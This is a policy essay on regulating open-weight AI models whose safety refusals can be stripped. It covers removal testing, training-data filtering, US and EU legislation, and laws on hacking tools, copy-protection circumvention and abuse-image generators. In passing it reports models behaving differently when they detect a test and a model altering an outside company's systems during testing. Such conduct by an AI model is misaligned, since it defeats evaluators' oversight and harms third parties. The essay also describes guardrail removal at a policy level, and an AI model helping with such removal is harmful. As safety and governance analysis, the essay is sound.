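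These measurements can be wrong. Tse and colleagues say that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, and a tester who gives up early will report too low a score. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow, so a reassuring result from a small version is weak evidence of how a larger one will behave. The framework calls for new tests whenever the developer materially changes a model's training data, tools or method of release.

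The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in stages, offering it as a service on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testing bodies published a joint assessment of the served version. On average, the model reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack, against step 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The staged release gave the governments time to test the model before its weights were public, but it left only four days for anyone to act on the findings. The assessment also did not show what the model could do with its remaining safeguards removed.

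Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more carefully, but a version stripped of its safety behavior was on sale within weeks. Gradual release gives a developer time to learn about a model, but it offers little protection against stripping unless the developer can cancel the last stage after a bad result.

### Who has published a removal test

In *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to try to remove their own models' guardrails before an open release and to publish the results. He writes that he knows of no major release whose developer has done so. He estimates that a competent team could determine whether a leading model's guardrails can be removed in a few weeks, at a small expense compared with training.

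OpenAI had published very similar work eleven months earlier, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025). Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its own high-risk threshold. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

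Hadley may have meant only tests of how well refusals resist removal. OpenAI largely assumed they could be removed and measured what the model could do without them, which is more useful for deciding whether to publish. If Hadley also meant studies like OpenAI's, his statement is too broad. But OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran the tests and benefited from the result, and the study covered only two subject areas. It does not show whether gpt-oss, with its refusals removed, would help someone plan an attack with a knife or a gun.

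Hadley's account of the usual practice is better supported. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observed that Meta had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They found no common standard for such decisions, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. For GLM-5.3, the results from a copy without safeguards came from a competitor, Anthropic, which published them after the release.

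Publishing these scores could show criminals which model to strip, though they can learn much the same by trying a few models. Publishing detailed results is a more reasonable concern. The developer could publish its thresholds, overall scores and decision, and give the methods and individual answers only to government testers. Outsiders could then hold the developer to its own rule without seeing details that might help criminals.

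### Protections that do not depend on refusal

If a stripped model scores too high, the developer has to reduce the model's dangerous knowledge or make the model harder to alter. Developers can reduce that knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to about 300 million word fragments of text on the subject, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

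OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, where it found one form of filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues, who cite this result, suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. Overall, filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific or engineering field. It does much less to change a general tendency, such as toxicity, or to remove a narrow topic within a field.

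Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because so much of it is dual-use. In October 2026 The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, and removing its refusals would not by itself undo that reduction. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over it. A model that is very good at programming can evidently work out a lot about breaking into computers without being trained on it directly.

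Users can include missing information with their questions, but this matters less in biology, where finding and understanding the right information may be the hard part, than in a task for which the user already has a manual.

Tamper-resistant training takes the second approach. Its designers try to tie the safeguards so closely to the rest of the model that the effort of removing them would be closer to that of training a new one. The Carnegie Mellon defence is broadly of this kind. Researchers have since defeated several other such defences, some with very little further training. Tse and colleagues add that common ways of evaluating these defences can make them look more durable than they are, so a developer should have someone else attack them before relying on them.

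A newer idea is to train certain abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the public version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. If it worked for large models, a developer could sell vetted customers access to the full model and publish a version without those parts. Companies would find this more attractive than making their models worse.

These measures do not fully solve the problem. No one has yet worked out how to build refusal into a model so deeply that removing it would also destroy the ability that made the model worth taking. Hadley calls this one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety and thinks almost nobody is funding work on it at scale. For now, filtering is a sensible requirement for biology and chemistry, and a removal test is the only way to tell whether it has worked.

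### The American review and the dispute of July 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing models before release. Under the order, agencies must also develop classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with the major AI laboratories to examine their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

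While agencies were working on the framework, reports emerged that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Many technology companies responded in July with an open letter defending open weights. They argued that open weights bring more people into the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers control over the systems they depend on. They also argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. To address distillation, they called for targeted legal and commercial measures.

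Some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

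Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought its last two claims were at least as likely to be wrong as right. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. The letter's signatories have better evidence in computer security, where Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model after American models refused to help. Both sides could be right about their own subject, which is a good reason to set separate thresholds for biology and computer security.

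Some suspect that Anthropic has a commercial motive for supporting a testing rule. The rule would bind Anthropic's own models, and Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities produce. But it would restrict open-weight developers more. If a closed model scores badly, its developer can add monitoring and still sell access, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot and may have to abandon the planned release. This would help companies like Anthropic commercially, but the difference arises because nobody can recall published weights, and a regulator would face it whoever had proposed the rule. Amodei's statement also leaves out a crucial detail, since it asks for tests of hacking, biological and alignment risks without specifying that testers should remove the refusals first.

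The campaign for open weights succeeded, and MacCarthy thinks it went too far. By August the voluntary review apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, since a company that declines risks export controls or some other intervention. The exclusion therefore rewards developers for publishing weights, which is the wrong decision to reward. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Publishing them would have removed the newer model from the review and also made it impossible to withdraw.

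A mandatory test also needs a consequence for models that fail. The journalist Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies, because copies of published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent, and points out that people need somewhere to download and run a model. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. This reply is persuasive for the biggest models, which few people can run without rented machines, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop. For developers outside the United States, MacCarthy would make testing a condition of selling to Americans and seek an agreement with China. Amodei also thinks that tests would have to be global, and that China has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks.

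The loss would be greatest in countries that cannot train models themselves. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of which have the chips that AI needs. If a developer offers a model only as a service, users elsewhere must send their data abroad. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects restrictions to push people towards informal channels and less regulated suppliers, where nobody can see what they do.

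That is plausible for a model already in circulation. But Gomes's main evidence concerns smuggled chips, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of them in violation of American export controls. Smugglers would have to steal weights that a developer has never published. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips, so that others could verify what a machine was running. These controls would not affect the many chips already in use, and they raise privacy concerns. In the meantime, a developer that withholds a model could at least offer cheap access and smaller, safer versions to the countries that lose most from that decision.

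### California and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

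SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, which is an advance on the federal review. But it doesn't require developers to test models with their refusals removed, and it sets no result that a model must achieve. A company could publish and follow a framework that ignores stripping and still comply with the law, though readers would be able to see the omission. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere, so official guidance that mentioned testing with refusals removed could influence practice beyond the state.

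The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Even if the weights are open, the developer must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code accounts for how little developers can monitor misuse after an open release by concentrating on safeguards before publication and on warning the people who build on the model.

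The Act is much weaker on what other people do to the model afterwards. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest counting a change as significant only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a model took $100 million of computing to train, a modifier would have to spend more than $33 million. By one estimate, stripping the safety behavior from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the changes that matter most for safety need almost no computing.

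Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy, because it would have to fall almost to zero to catch refusal removal and would then cover everyone who adapts a model to a new language or to a company's documents. A regulator could look at the effect of a change instead. Under the code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, the test is whether a modification significantly alters a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals from a very capable model arguably alters its systemic risk. Even then, the duties would fall on an uploader who may be anonymous and live outside Europe, so the rule would mainly affect businesses.

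European liability law has a similar reach. Gomes notes that the revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. A firm that sells access to a stripped model in Europe would have to take that liability seriously, but a hobbyist who gives the weights away would not.

### Three bills before Congress

American lawmakers have proposed stricter rules than California's or the federal review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

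The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent organisations.

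For open-weight models, when a regulator can act matters more than how its powers are worded. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An official could use that authority on a closed model after the first sign of trouble, but once weights are published, an order to hosts and cloud companies would not reach existing copies. Approval before release, as in MONITOR, suits open weights much better. Most of SAFE's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, which is a second timing problem.

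SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That might cover a model that escapes from a test and damages someone's computers. Fraud committed with a stripped copy is less likely to be covered, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

The July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and published the weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would have to assess the model again for the weight release.

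Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It excludes information already public in a similar form, unless the source is a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook in its defence, but not a rival's open-weight model. This would help prevent risk from rising gradually as each release is judged against the last.

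The bill deals less well with later changes to a model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer. A stripped copy probably still meets that definition, because the original training counts. But the person who stripped it used almost no computing and so is not a frontier developer, which means the bill would place no duties on anyone new for the copy.

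The text also treats unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The drafters presumably had intruders in mind, but for open-weight models the result would depend on the licence. Stripping a model under Apache 2.0 is authorised, so it would not count. Under a licence like Llama 4's, which forbids removing safety measures, every stripped copy might be an incident. It would make little sense for a stricter licence to produce more incidents, and a clearer definition could exclude weights the developer has published.

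Limits based on developer size can also exempt developers of capable models. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For independent assessments, the limits rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A start-up could train a leading open-weight model for a few hundred million dollars and fall below both sets of limits. Limits based on computing power have the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. A short capability test for every large open release would show which models needed the full assessment.

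The July bill covers any foreseeable risk to which a release materially contributes. Its framework duties do not explicitly require developers to assume that someone will remove a model's refusals, but thousands of stripped models have made that risk easy to foresee. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and it could include a removal test without further legislation.

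States could act before Congress does. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the July bill would have set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, and none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. California could therefore require developers to test whether safety behavior can be removed from a model before they release it openly.

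## Laws against tools: hacking software, copy-protection circumvention and abuse-image generators

The proposed rules for open releases put duties on a model's original developer and mostly don't cover the person who later removes its safety behavior. A ban on tools could reach that person. Legislators have banned programs for breaking into computers, programs for defeating copy protection and, most recently, AI models adapted to make images of child sexual abuse. Many tools also have honest users, so legislators have to decide whether a tool is criminal because of what its maker or supplier intended, what its maker designed it to do, or what effect it is likely to have.

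### Hacking tools in European law

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 member countries, requires its members to criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting data, and damaging data or systems. Article 6 adds the offence of making, selling, obtaining, importing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes. Collecting links to such programs can also count. The official commentary from the Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, explains that criminals' demand for these tools can create a black market, so the law should apply before anyone commits the crimes the tools are made for.

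After a long debate about dual-use programs, the drafters compromised by covering tools whose primary purpose, judged objectively, is to commit an offence. They expected this to exclude most dual-use programs. Covering only tools designed exclusively for crime would have made cases almost impossible to prove, while covering every tool would have made guilt depend entirely on the accused's state of mind. A prosecutor must also prove that the accused specifically intended someone to use the tool for a crime. Tools for authorised security testing fall outside the article, and a country may opt out of most of it.

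Britain dropped the design requirement. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, anyone who makes or supplies an "article" intending it for hacking commits an offence. According to the current text in *Computer misuse offences*, a supplier is guilty even if they only believe that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Parliament created the offence through the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006), whose official notes give a maximum sentence of two years. It originally covered people who obtained a tool in order to supply it, and Parliament extended it in 2015 to people who obtain one to commit their own crimes. The notes to that change, *Section 42*, quote a European Union directive that requires intent and has no rule like Britain's on belief.

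The word "likely" is hard to apply to popular programs. Suppose 10,000 people download a security tool and one in 500 uses it for hacking. The author can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it, but the chance that any particular copy has gone to a criminal is only 0.2%. The author of nearly every well-known security tool is at risk if "likely" refers to misuse by anyone, but almost none is if it refers to each copy. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the tool deliberately for crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it and how widely people use it honestly.

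Section 202c of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to prepare for data theft or interception by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. It took effect in August 2007, as the lawyer Ulrich Kerner notes in *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*. Security professionals objected that a program's purpose depends on who uses it. Three people who worked with such tools complained to the Constitutional Court, although none faced charges.

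The court declined to take up their complaints in May 2009 but told other courts how to read the section. Its decision, Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), limits the offence to programs whose purpose is the crime. The Chaos Computer Club is a German hackers' association. According to slides from one of its events, CCC's *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, someone must have developed or modified the program intending to commit the crime with it, and there must be objective signs of that intention, such as how its maker advertises it. A program does not qualify just because it would work for a crime. A tester who obtains real malware to check a client's defences also does not commit the offence, because the tester does not intend a crime.

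### Prosecutions and nervous researchers

The British cases have been easy to decide. In 2017 a court jailed Adam Mudd for two years, partly for running a service that customers had used to overwhelm websites with traffic in more than 1.7 million attacks. The following year Goncalo Esteves received two years for selling services that helped malware evade antivirus programs. Both men dealt directly with criminal customers, so the courts did not have to decide how the law applies to the author of a free, general-purpose tool.

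Such convictions seem to deter few people. In a 2019 study, Ben Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured attacks from services like Mudd's over five years. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single service reduced attacks briefly. An American operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with many takedowns, cut them by a third for at least ten weeks. These findings are useful evidence about paid services that run stripped models, but much less useful for downloadable files.

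German law worried honest people before the 2009 decision and for some time afterwards. The lead developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, stopped work in 2007 because of the new section. Writing for the software company ElcomSoft in *Password Recovery Tools Are Legal In Germany*, Korolkova (2009) reported that customers at German trade fairs always asked whether its products were legal. The company had an interest in announcing that they were, but in January 2013 a motion in a commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, still cited uncertainty in security companies and universities (Bundestag, 2013). The motion proposed a review of the law and, if necessary, more precise wording. A favourable court ruling evidently takes time to reassure people, particularly those without a lawyer to explain it.

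### Section 1201 and the 2024 exemption review

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids people to break technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. It also forbids supplying a tool if its maker designed it primarily to break such locks, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. Supplying a tool that does little else is therefore illegal even if the supplier intended and advertised it for another use.

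The law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but researchers have found them hard to rely on. After the recording industry threatened legal action in 2001, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in a music copy-protection system. Felten sued, the industry said it would not object, and his team presented the paper that August. The threat delayed the paper by only a few months, but a researcher with less support might have given up.

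American authorities also arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer at ElcomSoft, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas in July 2001 about the company's program for unlocking electronic books. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft the next year because prosecutors had not proved that it knowingly broke the law. A criminal conviction under section 1201 requires that proof, but a copyright owner can win a civil case without it.

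Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks for particular purposes. In the 2024 review, researchers asked for permission to get around controls on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but recommended refusal. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including account bans, and that an exemption would not remove them. The Librarian agreed. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

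An exemption would have done little for refusal removal, because it protects people who break copy protection but not people who distribute tools for breaking it. It is also not obvious that safety training counts as copy protection. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has the entire work, and the refusals only affect what it produces. A developer that objects to copies with the refusals removed has a stronger claim under its licence.

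### Code as speech in American courts

American law also limits how far the government can restrict published code. In the 1990s export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, holding that the constitution protects source code as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much power to block publication in advance. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, which makes Bernstein v. Department of Justice a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The government relaxed its export rules soon afterwards.

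In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on a program. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, which unscrambles DVDs, and film studios had obtained a court order that required its removal and forbade Corley to link to copies elsewhere. The judges agreed that code is speech, but held that a legislature may regulate what code does when a computer runs it if the rule serves a substantial public interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

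The film studios persuaded a court to stop Corley from publishing DeCSS, but the program was no harder to find, since hundreds of copies were already online and people had printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts twice acquitted Jon Johansen, who had helped write the program as a teenager.

The reasoning in Corley would probably help a government in the United States defend a narrow ban on refusal-removal programs, because the government could argue that the ban targets what the programs do. It would still need good evidence that the ban served a substantial interest, and nobody has yet measured how much harm refusal removal adds. A ban on papers that explain refusal removal would be much harder to defend. A paper has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, so the government would be restricting the ideas themselves.

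### Export controls and GitHub's rule on exploits

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls on products connected with "intrusion software", mainly because European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The new controls covered systems built to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

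Researchers objected that a detailed account of how to exploit a flaw could count as such technology. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a government licence to tell the company, which would obstruct the coordinated disclosure that keeps software safe. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its support for a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications. The department dropped the draft after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them hostile.

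In December 2017, the members revised the text to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and to define the controlled software more narrowly. The United States adopted its own version in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Most of that delay arose because the drafters had described a technical activity without considering who else carried it out.

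Export controls have had some effect on companies. Italy revoked the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the Wassenaar Arrangement exempts software and technology already in the public domain. A similar control on stripped models could affect a company that sells one privately to a foreign customer, but not a hobbyist who releases one publicly for free.

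In March 2021 a researcher posted a program on GitHub that exploited newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers. At the time, criminals were breaking into servers whose owners had not yet installed the patch. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the program. Researchers complained that GitHub was protecting its parent company and would have left up an attack on a competitor's product.

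GitHub consulted the public and adopted a clearer policy that June. The policy expressly permits exploits for research or education. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use code to disrupt an ongoing attack. It prefers to put the code behind a login rather than delete it, and the author can appeal.

This is a sensible compromise for exploits because the danger usually declines as people install the patch, and GitHub can then restore the code. It works less well for refusal removal, where a temporary restriction would have no natural end and GitHub may see no attack to disrupt.

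### Britain's ban on AI abuse-image generators

Britain has passed the clearest ban on AI models based on their purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers model weights as well as finished applications. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament created equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

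The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, and the government is bringing it into force in stages (law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The generator offence was not in the first stage in June, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed it as not in force on 25 August. The words "made or adapted for use" come from an amendment that the House of Lords considered on 2 March. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records the amendment as a drafting change for clarity.

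The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, judging by the factsheet's percentage increase. It also found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. These models have no legitimate public use to weigh against the harm, so banning them is far easier to justify than banning general-purpose models stripped of safety behavior.

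The accused's state of mind matters less under the law on abuse-image generators than under the laws on hacking tools. A prosecutor does not have to prove that a supplier intended anyone to create an image. Suppliers and possessors can escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the item was an abuse-image generator. A website operator that stores a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file contained and promptly removes it on finding out. This rule gives model hosts a strong reason to act on complaints but little reason to search for such models themselves.

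According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. The statute is less clear when someone removes the safeguards from a general image model to make legal pornography, knowing that the model can now also produce illegal images. A defendant could argue that illegal images were never the purpose, while a prosecutor could argue that one use among several is enough. A court will have to decide. The offence does not cover removing safeguards from a model that only writes text.

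Parliament also had to protect people who test models for this danger. Creating or possessing the images was already a crime, so developers could not check whether their own models would produce them, as the government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Act now lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to hold abuse-image generators for testing. A broader ban on stripped models would affect many more testers, and legislators would need to protect them from the start.

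A separate offence in the same Act covers tools for making fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. It has applied since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a supplier is guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for making such images. Describing the tool in vaguer terms will not protect the supplier if that is plainly all it does. The supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people from making images of others without consent.

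A paid service could use that defence much more easily than someone who gives away weights, because that person could take precautions only before releasing them. If a legislature applied this approach to stripped models, it would favour businesses that can monitor their customers over volunteers who cannot.

### Applying the tests to refusal removal

Legislators wrote none of these laws with refusal removal in mind. The hacking laws have a further gap because they ban only tools for committing another crime, such as breaking into a computer, and removing refusals from a model on one's own machine is not such a crime. To convict someone who wrote a general tool, a prosecutor would have to link the tool to a stripped model, and that model to an attack that somebody carried out or planned with it.

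| Test | General refusal-removal tool | Model marketed for attacks | Research paper | Legitimate work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent that someone commit a crime | Rarely caught | Caught if the marketing shows criminal intent | Almost never caught | Very little |
| Design purpose | Caught only if the law bans refusal removal itself | Usually caught | Not caught | Authorised attack testing |
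| Likely effect | Probably caught | Caught, along with similar models under other names | Possibly caught | Fine-tuning, safety testing, teaching and defensive research |

An intent test would rarely apply to a program like Heretic, because its author can truthfully say that people use stripped models for fiction, security work or uncensored conversation. Britain's rule on belief is riskier for authors, since one who reads news reports about criminals using the tool can hardly deny knowing about that use. If that knowledge were enough, a cautious author might withdraw a tool after news reports of criminal use. Nobody knows how many users are honest and how many are criminals, though those numbers would matter a great deal.

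A legislature could instead ban programs designed to remove refusals. Such a ban would clearly cover Heretic, but it would also cover the private software that a developer writes to test its own model before release. An exemption for authorised testing, like the one in the Budapest Convention, would protect a company that has the developer's permission to test a model. It might not protect an independent academic, whose work may be most valuable when the developer would prefer not to know the result.

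A law that banned tools based on their effect would be broader still. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a ban on software that makes it possible to remove refusals could cover most of the programs people use to adapt models. Limiting the ban to tools that do little else, as section 1201 does for copy protection, would spare general fine-tuning software. Heretic's author would still have to argue that uncensored chat and fiction count as other uses of the tool, rather than as reasons to remove refusals.

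A model marketed for attacks is easier to deal with. An advertisement that promises to help buyers break into other people's computers is evidence of both intent and purpose, and would easily meet the German court's requirement of objective signs. But honest security testers also want such models and describe them in similar terms, so a criminal law would need evidence beyond the name, such as instructions for attacking strangers or support for customers who admit to crimes.

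A seller who avoids saying such things would usually escape a purpose test, even if the model were identical. An effect test would cover that seller, but a law aimed only at effect would also have to deal with unaltered models that rarely refuse, such as GLM-5.2. It would then be regulating dangerous capability in general, and tests before release suit that better than criminal charges afterwards.

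The case against restricting publication is clearest for research papers. A scientist who explains how refusals work normally intends to inform other scientists, and the paper has that purpose even if someone later builds a tool from it. A law would cover such a paper only if it judged papers by their effect rather than their purpose. That law would also cover much of the research on making refusals harder to remove, because that research has to describe the attacks.

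British law makes it an offence to possess a manual on sexually abusing children, and the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says the new Act extends this to guidance on making abuse images with AI. The existing offence allows a defence of legitimate reason. A paper on model refusals in general gives no guidance on abusing anyone, so it falls well outside even this unusually strict law.

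## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Laws on tools mostly don't apply to scientific papers, and governments seldom try to block their publication. In December 2011, however, the US government asked the journals Science and Nature to omit the methods from two papers on bird flu. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), an article by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented. About six months later, both papers were in print with their methods included.

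### The experiments and the request

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. By May 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nearly all the people infected had been in close contact with poultry. The virus rarely spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. Two teams with US government funding set out to learn more, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people.

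That autumn the government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that people could misuse. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but withhold the details a reader would need to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government relayed the advice to the journals but had no authority to enforce it. Gottron and Shea note that an earlier attempt to sway a publisher had failed.

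The editors agreed to consider shortened papers only if researchers and health officials who needed the details had some way to get them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they eventually extended to a year. In February, a WHO meeting of 22 experts, including both team leaders, favoured publishing the full papers later.

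The board met again in late March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why redaction failed

Officials had promised in December to set up a secure system for sharing the withheld details, but by March they had not found a workable one. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials said legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. The board therefore had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

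Export law was one of the obstacles. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from controls on weapons-related technology, but only while scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit access to keep the details from terrorists, they lost the exemption. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting needed American and Dutch export licences to read the revised papers, and had to hand back their copies afterwards.

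Under international health agreements, countries where flu viruses circulate supply samples to foreign laboratories and expect to share in the benefits of the research in return. Some might have sent fewer samples if the United States had kept the results from them. The WHO group considered a system for restricting access too hard to build quickly under so many national and international rules, and called redaction "not viable" for these papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

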